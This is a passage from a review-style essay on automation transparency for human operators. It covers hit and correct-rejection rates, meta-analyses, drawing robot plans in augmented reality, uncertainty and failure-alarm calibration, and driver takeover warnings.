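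High transparency raised hit rates considerably. People also made correct decisions faster, reported less workload, and rated the system higher for trust and usability. But the correct rejection rate didn't change, so people followed as much wrong advice as before, even though the evidence against it was now on the screen. Showing some participants how confident the Recommender was in its advice made no overall difference.

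Tatasciore and colleagues nevertheless report that discrimination between right and wrong advice improved. This is correct in the technical sense, but it is easy to misread. They use two measures from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no judgements from imperfect evidence. If H is the hit rate and C the correct rejection rate, the measures are

d′ = z(H) + z(C)

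c = −½ [z(H) − z(C)]

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to agree. Because d′ adds the two rates together, it can rise through hits alone.

Some invented numbers show the consequences. Suppose an adviser is right on 75 missions and wrong on 25.

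| Display | Right advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 60 | 15 | 75 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Detailed, raises hits only | 69 | 15 | 84 | 1.66 | −0.58 |
| Detailed, makes all advice more persuasive | 70 | 8 | 78 | 1.03 | −0.98 |

The display that raises only hits produces the Western Australian pattern. The operator's ability to tell good advice from bad improves by about half, but the operator still follows ten wrong recommendations. The most persuasive display also leads to more correct decisions than the sparse one, but the operator follows 17 wrong recommendations and is slightly worse at telling good advice from bad.

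An experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), also on managing uncrewed vehicles, may have included a display like the persuasive one. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency in that experiment increased the bias towards agreeing, lowered the correct rejection rate and worsened discrimination. Van de Merwe and colleagues appear to include the same experiment in their review but count it as an improvement in decision accuracy. Both descriptions could be true, as in the example with invented numbers, because correct advice was common enough for extra agreement to raise the total score.

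One explanation for why people don't use the evidence in front of them is that they check information when they expect checking to help. If advice is right three times out of four, most checks only confirm it. An experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), which Tatasciore and colleagues summarise, fits this explanation. Participants learned in advance how reliable the advice would be in each block of missions. Greater transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability.

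People can also rely on transparency instead of checking the advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that transparency led people to verify the advice less often and decide faster, but did not make their decisions more accurate. The 2024 display may have encouraged the same habit. It put a green border round the better-scoring vehicle on each graph, so participants could see which vehicle the graphs supported without comparing any graph with the map.

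Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to make them more accurate. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, some participants received a message when their trust was out of line with the software's performance, asking them to take their time and check the display. The message didn't improve their accuracy, but greater transparency did. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that only people with better attentional control, the ability to direct and hold their attention, became more accurate with the fuller display. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, transparency didn't offset the harm of cutting decision time from 25 seconds to 12.

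The first convoy experiment is an exception to this pattern, because reasons there raised correct rejections and left hits almost unchanged. Its explanations took less work to use, since supervisors could compare a reason with a message from the commander, while participants in the Western Australian task had to compare up to three sets of bars and symbols with a map, a table of weights and a list of alerts. The convoy group without reasons also rejected less than half of the wrong advice, so it had plenty of room to improve. Nobody has directly tested whether these differences explain the result, but the contrast suggests putting an agent's reason next to the one observation that could disprove it. For the kitchen robot, that would mean displaying "heavier than expected" beside a close-up of the cup's handle.

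### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Some of the most realistic evidence comes from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in full-scale plant simulators. Unlike people in most approval experiments, these crews had to detect and respond to faults.

The displays in the first two experiments showed the activity of small pieces of automation, such as individual controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions, beside the equipment they controlled. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that crews responded faster to upsets, caught more deviations, completed more of their tasks and found the work less complex.

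The second experiment also tested spoken and visual messages about the automation. Crews rated their situation awareness higher when the messages identified the failed equipment and gave the cause than when the messages only identified the equipment. The messages that gave a cause are unusually close to a handover briefing that does the same. However, the ratings came from SART, a self-rating scale, so the crews may have become more confident rather than more aware.

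The results were very different in the third experiment, where software carried out a whole plant start-up and separate displays showed its current step, alerts, planned actions and history. The crews' awareness and workload did not improve, and the crews became worse at noticing deviations and verifying system information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention.

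The automation and the displays both changed between the second and third experiments, so the results can't establish how much of the harm came from separating the displays. Still, an operator who takes over a robot will also have to divide their attention if the diagnosis is in one window and the camera picture in another.

### What happens when researchers pool the studies

The findings of reviews of this literature seem hard to reconcile. Van de Merwe and colleagues saw a beneficial trend. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) also found benefits. But *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) found little evidence that designers can apply transparency as a general principle.

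| Review | Studies | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 experiments | Compared the direction of results by type of task | Beneficial trend, strongest for proposals and supervision |
| Sargent and colleagues | 81 studies | Partial statistical analysis | Benefits |
| Rajabiyazdi | 46 eligible experiments, 10 in the main pooled comparison | Random-effects meta-analysis | No demonstrated average benefit to task performance |

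Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed work published in English between 2000 and early January 2021. They found 1,714 records, removed 139 duplicates, and screened the remaining 1,575 by title and abstract. They read 59 of these in full, and 17 met the criteria. To qualify, an experiment had to concern a safety-critical field, compare different amounts of transparency, and measure situation awareness, mental workload or performance.

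The reviewers compared which results had improved, worsened or stayed the same. This was reasonable, since many of the studies reported too few statistics to pool, but it gives no average effect. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, and the reviewers advise caution about the smaller studies. They also excluded technical reports, which is how Boyce and colleagues published their null result and Wright and colleagues published their mixed one. Versions of such work published elsewhere could still qualify, but excluding technical reports can bias a review towards positive findings if journals are less willing to publish null results.

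Sargent and colleagues covered far more studies. Tatasciore and colleagues cite this meta-analysis among the evidence that transparency can improve the use of automation without adding time or workload. In a comparison of the reviews, Rajabiyazdi describes the meta-analysis's statistical claims as partial and notes that it gives no basis for deciding which studies are comparable. Rajabiyazdi wrote a competing review, but the criticism is serious because an average over 81 very different studies may not apply to any particular display.

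Rajabiyazdi's inclusion rules were stricter in some ways. Rajabiyazdi included only randomised controlled trials set in uncertain, vulnerable situations, where the experimenters had disclosed information about the automation and measured some aspect of human performance or trust. Rajabiyazdi then separated studies that added one type of information from those that added two or more. The best-known result pools ten studies that compared a display with one added type of information, such as the automation's reasons, to an otherwise similar display without it.

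The random-effects method assumes that transparency's true effect varies from one study to the next. The result of study i is

dᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where dᵢ is the observed effect in standard deviations, μ is the average true effect, uᵢ is how far this study's true effect departs from that average, and eᵢ is sampling error. The variance of uᵢ, written τ², measures how much the true effects differ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten studies give an average effect of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit. If τ, the standard deviation of true effects across systems, is 0.5, a new system's true effect would probably fall within a much wider range, from about −0.9 to 1.5. A company about to install a display would care more about this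 second range, because its display might be one of those that do harm.

According to the summary in Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, the ten studies are not enough to conclude that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies. This doesn't show that transparency has no effect. The analysis was also unfinished in 2023, when Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed publication bias or study quality, or pooled the results for trust, workload and situation awareness.

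Much of the disagreement between Van de Merwe and colleagues and Rajabiyazdi comes from differences in what they examined. Van de Merwe and colleagues asked which way the results tended to point, and their studies often added several kinds of information at once. Rajabiyazdi asked whether adding one kind has a dependable average effect on task performance. Studies can find more improvements than setbacks and still not support a general prediction, especially when different implementations in similar contexts have produced contradictory results, as the TorCHI abstract for Rajabiyazdi's talk notes.

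The phrase "task performance" also hides the difference between hits and correct rejections. If advice is right with probability p, overall accuracy is

pH + (1 − p)C

When p, the proportion of advice that is correct, is 0.75, a rise in the hit rate adds three times as much to overall accuracy as an equal rise in the correct rejection rate. A display that only makes people accept more advice, right or wrong, can therefore look helpful when tested with a reliable adviser and harmful with an unreliable one. A pooled average mixes these cases, but meta-analysts could separate them if experimenters always reported both rates and the reliability of the advice.

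More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) is a meta-analysis of adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between people and machines as conditions change. It found lower workload and moderate gains in performance, but changing who does the work doesn't test what the display should show. New transparency experiments are at least getting larger. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports one experiment with 208 people and another with 163.

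### Choosing a plan is not taking over a robot

Most participants in this research were not operators. Twelve of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used people without expertise in the task, typically students or local residents. Only four used subject experts, and the review counts ordinary car drivers as experts. Experiments with students can reveal general tendencies, but students have less knowledge for judging an agent's explanation and less reason to care about the outcome. Wright and colleagues dismissed five participants across their two experiments for falling asleep.

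Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies with experts have also generally found better performance with transparency. They warn that experts in practice often supervise or monitor automation instead of judging isolated proposals, and that designers should take care where decisions are urgent. An average across experts isn't enough, because the nuclear experiments found both clear benefits and harm within one research programme.

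The approval task is a larger problem. Participants choose between two plans, one of which is always right, so anyone who rejects the wrong plan automatically gets the right one. The kitchen operator who rejects a harder lift still has to discover the cable, and a correct rejection rate doesn't measure whether they could do that.

Participants also practise far more than an operator can with a rare fault. Those in the 2024 experiment completed 20 missions without help before starting, then saw 100 missions with each display. They knew the Recommender would often be wrong, and they learned after every mission whether it had been right. An operator who meets a particular failure twice a year gets no such chance to learn when to distrust the diagnosis, and may be used to a system whose advice is nearly always sound.

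Finally, these experiments start timing too late to measure a takeover. When a recommendation appeared in the convoy task, participants had already been travelling with the vehicles and knew the map, and the simulation paused from when they acknowledged the message until they decided. The extra three to five seconds they took with the fuller map therefore did not delay the convoy. The kitchen operator arrives without that background, and the robot's base keeps rolling while they read.

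## Experiments on drawing the robot's intended path and motion

A picture might spare the kitchen operator some of that reading. The operator could see a line across the floor to the table leg instead of a message that the base is moving towards it.

Most such displays start with a motion planner, software that works out a route from the robot's current position to a goal. The route is a series of positions for a wheeled base, or a series of timed joint angles for an arm. Another program uses the robot's dimensions to calculate where every part will be at each time, then converts those positions to the viewpoint of a projector, camera or headset. A projector can put arrows on the floor, a screen can show a line over the operator's video, and a headset can show a ghost robot, a virtual copy placed where the real one will be.

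*ERUPT* (2025), a toolkit for headsets, previews an arm's motion with a ghost robot. The user drags the ghost's hand to a goal and requests a plan, then walks around the moving ghost to check its distance from obstacles before starting the real arm.

In *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) found that people had to watch an animation several times to inspect a whole motion. Drawing only the hand's path would be simpler, but it leaves out the elbow, which can also hit things. They chose a row of ghost arms along the route, shaded from light to dark to show the direction.

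### When the drawing and the scene don't line up

The drawing is only as good as the match between the robot's coordinates and the viewer's. If p is a point in the robot's coordinates, the program draws it at

p′ = Rp + t

where R is a rotation and t is a shift, both found by calibration. Rosen and colleagues calibrated by hand: the wearer grabbed a life-size virtual robot and moved it until it covered the real one. A rotation error of 2 degrees would move the drawing by about 5 cm at a distance of 1.5 metres. Even after calibration, Rosen and colleagues noticed a drift of several centimetres over long use. An overlay that is 5 cm off can show the arm clearing a cup that it is about to knock over.

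Delay causes a similar error on video. If the program draws the robot's latest position over a picture that is 0.3 seconds old, an arm moving at half a metre per second will appear 15 cm behind its overlay. Matching each drawing to the time stamp of its video frame removes the offset, though the operator still sees the movement late. A fixed correction works only if the delay is steady. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which small, stable delays disrupted remote control less than highly variable ones.

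An operator who sees a ghost arm beside the real one can't tell whether the robot has missed its target or the overlay is misaligned. The overlay's alignment is easy to check when the robot is stopped. If the display draws the arm's current position and the drawing doesn't cover the arm in the picture, the operator shouldn't trust the rest of the overlay either.

According to Szafir (2019), in *Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality*, the HoloLens headset used in several of these studies could show virtual images only within a window of 30 by 17.5 degrees, roughly 1 metre by 60 cm at a distance of 2 metres. Projectors need controlled lighting, and objects in the way block the beam. Floor projection has an advantage for a remote operator, though, because the camera films the arrows along with the floor, so video delay can't misalign them.

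### People who share a room with the robot

Most experiments on drawn plans involve people near a robot who need to predict its movements. They don't have to control it or work out why it stopped.

In *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, by Michael Walker and colleagues (2018), 60 people wore a HoloLens while collecting materials from workstations in a laboratory. A drone used the same workstations and had priority, so anyone who misjudged where it was going lost time. Szafir, a co-author, describes five groups of equal size. One group saw no drawings and had to go by the direction the drone was facing. The others each saw one of the following:

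- the drone's route as a series of waypoints, with timers for its arrival and departure
- an arrow showing its immediate motion
- virtual features that let the drone appear to look where it was going
- a small map of its current position, with a pointer when it was out of view

The waypoints, the arrow and the gaze all significantly reduced the time people lost to interruptions. The map didn't, presumably because people needed to know where the drone would be next. Only the waypoints significantly improved ratings of how clear the drone's intentions were. The study found gains in speed and preference, but its evidence of how accurately people predicted the drone's movements was indirect, based on the time they lost.

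Rosen and colleagues measured how accurately 32 people judged whether each of 14 arm motions would hit blocks on a table. Half of the motions would hit them. On a monitor, participants saw a 3D model of the arm, its planned poses and a depth camera's scan of the table, and changed the viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard. In the headset, they saw the same planned poses over the real table and could walk around it. With no drawing of the planned motion, they watched the arm move and pressed a button if they expected a collision.

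| Display | Correct judgements | d′ | Seconds per judgement | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, arm moving | 60% | 0.79 | Not comparable | 37 |
| Monitor | 66% | 0.94 | 19.4 | 42 |
| Headset | 76% | 1.79 | 12.0 | 35 |

The headset was significantly faster and more accurate than the monitor, and all 32 people enjoyed it most. But they still misjudged about one motion in four with it, compared with the half they would have misjudged by guessing. The comparison with the condition without a drawing is weaker because everyone completed that condition first.

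The monitor result is more relevant to remote operators. Monitor users saw the same plan as headset users but weren't significantly more accurate than people who saw no plan. Much of the headset's advantage may have come from walking around a real table, which a remote operator can't do.

The evidence for other kinds of display is more limited. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) reviews earlier experiments with floor projection. In one, people could usually identify a robot's intended direction quickly from projected arrows. In another, projection encouraged people to choose a safer path. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot’s Eyes* describes an experiment in which 58 people viewed a mobile robot's goal, route and safety zone on a phone. They averaged 86.5% on situation-awareness questions based on SAGAT. The university concludes that the drawings helped people anticipate the robot,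 but it doesn't describe a comparison group without the drawings, so the score can't show how much the drawings helped.

### Operators who are already in control

In experiments with operators, displays mostly show the expected result of the operator's own commands rather than the robot's intended path. Someone steering a robot already knows the goal and needs to know what the next push on the joystick will do.

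In one experiment that Szafir describes, 18 people, seven of them from a local drone club, flew a real drone to points around a laboratory. With one display, they steered a ghost drone and the real one followed after a short delay. With another, they used the ghost to set waypoints, which they could edit during the flight. They took an average of 186 seconds with the first display, 184 with the second and 260 with ordinary controls. In a final trial where they could choose freely, they used waypoints 82% of the time and never used ordinary controls, although some people felt that waypoints disconnected them from the drone. The experiment measured speed and preference but not accuracy. Some of the time saved with waypoints may have come from the drone flying itself between them.

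A drawing can become less useful as the operator learns. In *Assisting MoCap-Based Teleoperation of Robot Arm using Augmented Reality Visualisations* (2025), people controlled a robot arm by moving their own arm, while a virtual arm was drawn beside the robot's. Most found the virtual arm more helpful for learning the controls than as permanent guidance.

An operator with several robots may not know where to look for the drawing. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) had nine pairs of students use tablets to control nine shared robots. Arrows drawn over the robots showed their headings, but only while the tablet's camera pointed at the robots. Panels at the edge of the screen showed which robots were busy or had an error. The students rated the information best when they had both arrows and panels, but their overall trust was highest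 with the panels alone. These ratings don't establish that the students controlled the robots any better.

### Driving with a delay

Drawing the predicted result of a command is more useful when the operator has to wait to see the real one. In *Every Move You Make* (Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues, 2026), 24 novices drove a simulated rover over moon-like terrain. Each keypress took 2.56 seconds to have a visible effect, the minimum time for a signal to travel to the Moon and back. The rover could turn at 0.3 radians per second, so anyone who held the turn key until the picture moved had already committed the rover to a 44-degree turn.

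The path display didn't need a planner. It calculated the rover's speed v and turning rate ω from the speeds of its left and right wheels,

v = (v_L + v_R) / 2 and ω = (v_R − v_L) / d

where d is the distance between the wheels. It then added up the motion from the commands still on their way and drew the result on the ground. A second display replaced the path with a timeline of those commands, and a third surrounded the path with a cone showing how far the rover might stray from it. Every participant used all three, as well as delayed video alone.

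| Display | Mean time (s) | Runs that hit the 300 s limit | Mean number of long pauses | Mental demand (0–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed video only | 198.5 | 2 of 24 | 7.8 | 13.2 |
| Timeline of commands | 204.2 | 4 of 24 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Path | 138.3 | 0 of 24 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Path with cone | 184.8 | 2 of 24 | 6.7 | 9.3 |

People were significantly faster with the plain path than with any other display, and most preferred it. The cone reduced mental demand but didn't significantly reduce the time. Cardinaels and colleagues attribute much of the path's benefit to people pausing less often to let the picture catch up. Each extra pause was associated with about 4 more seconds, so four fewer pauses would explain only about 16 of the 60 seconds saved. Better steering between pauses may explain much of the rest. The experiment didn't measure situation awareness. It also had no separate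 measure of accuracy, because boundaries kept the rover on its route.

The path is also drawn as if the wheels never slip. As an invented example, suppose a rover's wheels are 30 cm apart, and one moves at 0.20 metres per second while slipping slows the other to 0.19. The rover will be about 2 cm to the side of the drawn line after 2.56 seconds, but about 32 cm after 10 seconds. Cardinaels and colleagues give 6 to 10 seconds as the expected delay for NASA's VIPER lunar rover. They suggest drawing a shorter path when the prediction becomes less reliable.

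Even a perfect path is drawn over an old camera image. If a person has stepped in front of the robot since the camera took that image, the operator will still see a clear route. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) tests whether existing video-generating models can predict the current view. The operator would then steer by a prediction that looks like a camera image.

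### Correcting a stopped arm from another room

*Mixed Reality Outperforms Virtual Reality for Remote Error Resolution in Pick-and-Place Tasks* (Kumar, Simangunsong and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a takeover. In its scenario, a robot arm has scattered six cubes and halted. A remote operator has to find the cubes, check the stickers underneath and sort them into two bins. Twenty-one students and staff did this with three displays, all in the same headset. The first showed only two camera feeds. The virtual-reality display added a virtual robot on a virtual table, while the mixed-reality display put the virtual robot on the real table in front of the participant.

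The 20 people in the analysis took an average of 4 minutes 16 seconds with the cameras, 4:15 in virtual reality and 3:57 in mixed reality. Mixed reality was significantly faster than both alternatives, and people found it easier to use. They also rated it less demanding than the cameras, though not significantly less demanding than virtual reality. The paper doesn't compare how accurately people sorted the cubes with each display.

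This gain is modest, and it doesn't show that drawing a plan helps, because the robot stayed still until the operator chose a cube. The virtual displays showed the robot's current position and the area its camera covered. Virtual reality offered much the same information and was no faster than the cameras, so the gain probably came from the real table, which gave people something to judge distances against.

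Participants also knew what had gone wrong before they started. Kumar and colleagues recorded how long people took to place their first cube, which includes the time they needed to orient themselves. They used this measure as a control variable and didn't compare it between displays. If mixed reality helped people orient themselves sooner, controlling for it would hide part of the benefit.

### When the plan is what failed

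Drawing the robot's plan helps a co-worker because the robot is likely to follow it. After a failure, however, the robot may have no plan to draw. The planner may have failed to find a route, the software may have deleted the plan when the robot stopped, or the robot may use a learned policy that never produced one.

The display can show what the robot's camera covers even when there is no plan to draw. In another experiment that Szafir describes, 48 people used a drone to photograph targets. Drawing the edges of the camera's view over the room cut the average time from 240 seconds with a standard tablet app to 141, and average crashes from 2.2 per person to 0.25. The accuracy of the photographs rose from 31% to 63%. These operators could see the drone directly, so a remote operator might gain less.

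If a plan does remain, it may be wrong. If the kitchen robot's map doesn't include the child, the drawn path could run straight through the child, and the operator would see the mistake at once. It is much harder to spot that the robot has wrongly recorded the cup as heavy, because a lift that will bring down the lamp can follow the same path as a harmless one. A line drawn above the cup may also draw attention away from the cable. The display also needs to label which plan it is drawing, since the robot may already have replaced the failed plan with one for a second attempt.

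A more useful picture for a takeover might show the abandoned plan beside the path the robot actually took. The robot would have to save both, with times from the same clock. At each time t, the program would calculate the gap

e(t) = |x_actual(t) − x_planned(t)|

and mark where it first exceeded the robot's normal error. In the kitchen, the operator might see the following.

| What went wrong | The two paths | What the operator still has to find out |
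|---|---|---|
| A cable snagged the cup | The hand falls behind the plan just above the table | Whether the cup is heavy or caught |
| The cup slipped | The hand follows the plan | Where the cup went |
| The software lost sight of the cup | The paths match until the arm stops | Why it stopped |
| The robot misjudged its own position | The paths match each other but not the video | Whether the robot or the overlay is out of line |

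The paths would need time marks, like the timers on Walker's waypoints. Without them, an arm that followed the right route too slowly would appear to be moving correctly.

The closest test of this idea is *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026). Under impedance control, an arm behaves as if a spring connected it to a target position, so the force grows as the arm gets further from the target. At a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, for example, a 2 cm gap produces a force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. An augmented reality headset showed the normally hidden target and its distance from the arm's actual position. In an experiment with 17 people, this cut the time for lifting tasks by 24% but made no difference to sliding tasks, and it didn't significantly change workload or usability ratings.

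A gap between the planned and actual positions would show the kitchen operator that the motionless arm was still pulling on the cup, and how hard. But the 17 participants were controlling a working robot themselves. Researchers don't appear to have tested whether seeing both positions helps an operator who has just arrived diagnose a failure.

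## Experiments on showing what the robot is unsure of

A path drawn across the kitchen floor looks just as definite when the robot is guessing as when it is sure. Designers can add a number, a colour or a symbol for uncertainty, but these displays often merge three different quantities:

- Perception uncertainty is about what the sensors see, such as whether the object on the table is a cup.
- Policy uncertainty is about which movement to make next.
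- The failure estimate is a score for how likely the task is to fail, whatever the reason.

In the kitchen, the three can point in different directions.

| Situation | Perception uncertainty | Policy uncertainty | Failure estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam has fogged the camera | High | Probably high | Depends on whether the robot can still find the cup |
| Two identical cups stand side by side, and either will do | Low | High | Low |
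| The software has missed the cable, and the arm keeps pulling | Low | Low | High, if the software has learned from similar failures |

The missed cable is the most dangerous case, because a display of perception or policy uncertainty would show low uncertainty just as the robot was about to bring down the lamp.

### Where the numbers come from

An object detector, software that finds objects in a camera image, gives each object it reports a score, usually between 0 and 1. Each score applies to a location in the image, so a display can show it there. Objects that the detector misses get no score. *RAFAIL* (2026) scores the relationships between objects by how unusual they look, which could in principle draw attention to a cup touching something it shouldn't.

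Policy uncertainty comes from comparing predictions. Many learned policies predict a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then predict again. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, measure how well consecutive predictions agree. If a policy predicts ten movements and makes five, the remaining five should resemble the first five of the next prediction. The inconsistency is

c = (1/M) Σ |a_old,j − a_new,j|

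where M is the number of overlapping movements (here five), and a_old,j and a_new,j are the old and new predictions for the jth of them. Another method, STAC, samples many predictions at each step and measures how far the overlapping parts shift, as a group, from one step to the next. Agreement isn't proof of success, because a stuck arm can keep predicting the same useless movement. Ma and colleagues therefore also look for unusually small or large movements.

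The failure estimate comes from a failure detector, typically a small neural network trained on recordings of successful and failed runs. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, built one that computes a failure score from the policy's internal signals at every step. An alarm goes off the first time the score reaches a threshold.

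A failure detector's score may not be a probability. In *ReAP* (2026), the detector's target score is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one. Halfway through a run that is certain to fail, the ideal score is therefore 0.5. An operator who saw this displayed as "50%" would be badly misled about the chance of failure. *ReAP* also separates the risk visible in the current scene from the risk of the movements the policy proposes next. An operator might need to repair something in the first case but only block a movement in the second.

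### What calibration means

A stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Suppose the kitchen robot diagnoses ten stops and gets seven right. If it gives 70% confidence every time, it is calibrated, but the numbers don't help the operator find the three mistakes. If it gives 80% to five diagnoses, four of them right, and 60% to the other five, three of them right, it is also calibrated and slightly more useful. If it gives 95% every time, it is overconfident.

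Ten cases are far too few to check calibration. Even a robot that is right 70% of the time in the long run will get exactly seven out of ten cases right only about 27% of the time.

Robotics researchers often calibrate alarms with conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past runs so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. For example, the threshold could be the highest failure score seen across nine successful runs. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, each of the ten runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has a one in ten chance of setting off a false alarm. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same idea, but takes each run's highest score and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores.

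This guarantee covers only false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) points out that a similar guarantee about missed failures would require recordings of failures, which its method deliberately avoids using. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, which is doubtful for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Confidence labels on advice

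If poor calibration were the main problem with confidence displays, well-calibrated labels should help. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the 2024 vehicle-selection experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. For 67 of the 131 students, the software labelled each recommendation "somewhat confident" or "highly confident". Participants learned beforehand that these labels meant a 60% and a 90% chance of being correct, and the experimenters set the software's accuracy to match exactly.

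The labels had no significant overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload, trust or usability. People did pay attention to them, however.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations per 100 missions | 30 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendations per 100 missions | 20 | 5 |
| Hit rate | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| Seconds per correct decision | 12.0 | 10.3 |

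With the lower label, people relied less on the advice, so they caught more mistakes but also rejected more good advice. They also took longer. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) was about the same with either label.

The labels may not have helped because the students were already checking the advice about as much as was worthwhile. Based on the rates in the table, they made about 41 correct decisions in every 50 "somewhat confident" missions and 44 in every 50 "highly confident" ones. Accepting all the advice would have given 30 and 45. Someone who accepted every "highly confident" recommendation and did as well as the students on the rest would have made only about one more correct decision per 100 missions.

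The result for the detailed display, which showed the software's calculations, was more discouraging. Tatasciore and colleagues had thought that a low-confidence label might prompt people to check those calculations for mistakes. The label made people more doubtful but didn't identify which graphs might be wrong. On "somewhat confident" missions, people rejected 75% of the wrong advice with the detailed display and 74% with the sparse one.

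Pilots did better with confidence information in an earlier experiment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, and the other half saw its continually updated confidence. Pilots who saw the system's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and, according to Tatasciore and colleagues, were less prone to follow wrong advice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

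Tatasciore and colleagues attribute the difference to how often low-confidence advice was right in each experiment. The icing system was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% when its confidence was low. Pilots could therefore do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some said they did so, although this meant rejecting some correct advice. In the 2024 experiment, even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so automatically rejecting it was not a good strategy.

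A confidence label is therefore most useful when it changes what the operator should do. The kitchen operator needs to look at the cup whether the robot is 60% or 90% sure that it is heavy. But a label could be more useful under time pressure. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded alarms worked better than on-off alarms in experiments where people had a second task, perhaps because they had less time to check for themselves.

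### Warning drivers before a takeover

Driving experiments have found clearer benefits, mostly because the display prompts drivers to look up before anything goes wrong. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed some drivers an uncertain-looking face on the instrument panel when the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, these drivers had a longer time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. They also appeared to have better situation awareness.

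Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars to show how uncertain the car was. According to *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), drivers with the bars could spend longer looking away from the road and still took over faster than drivers without them.

Kunze and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, with 34 drivers. While the car drove itself along a simulated motorway, the drivers searched for targets on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility in steps from about 1,000 metres to 90. One group saw an animated heartbeat, which sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. After 20 minutes, the car signalled the drivers to take over, 7 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

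Measuring only takeover time would have missed the heartbeat group's advantage. They took over in 2.09 seconds on average, not significantly faster than the other group's 2.36. But their minimum time to collision was 2.77 seconds, compared with 1.64 for the other group, and they swerved less sharply. They had also answered more SAGAT questions correctly during a pause midway through the drive.

Eye tracking suggests how the display helped. In the last 40 seconds before the takeover request, when the fog was thickest, the heartbeat group moved about 22% of their viewing time away from the tablet, almost all of it to the road. The other group, in the same fog, didn't significantly change where they looked.

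The heartbeat also had drawbacks. Drivers who had it completed fewer tablet tasks even in clear weather, reported more effort, and spent about 12% of their time before the request looking at the display itself. In later thesis work, Alexander Kunze tested a display that drivers could notice from the corner of their eye and found that it needed fewer glances and, as a result, less effort.

A warning can also help people understand the request that follows. In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, an online study of 60 people, Tekkesinoglu and Lars Kunze (2025; a different Kunze) gave some participants an uncertainty alert before the takeover request. The alert helped them understand why the car was asking and made switching tasks modestly easier.

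These benefits may not carry over to remote operators. A driver who notices the heartbeat speeding up has time to look at the road and obviously knows to look there, but an operator who joins after a robot has stopped has missed the warning period.

### Marking what the software has detected

Outlining objects shows people where to look. Gao, Wu and colleagues, in *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers’ Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022), tested this with 20 people in a driving simulator. While an automated car waited at junctions, the display drew red boxes around some pedestrians and blue boxes around some cars. A second later, the simulation froze, the road users disappeared and participants had to say where those road users had been.

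People correctly located 60% of the highlighted road users and 52% of the others, but the difference wasn't significant. In light traffic, boxes helped them notice a pedestrian crossing the far side of the junction and a car at the far right. In dense traffic, boxes made them significantly worse at remembering cars in the centre of the view. Gao and colleagues suggest that those cars were already easy to see, so the boxes mainly added to a heavy workload. They didn't report takeover times.

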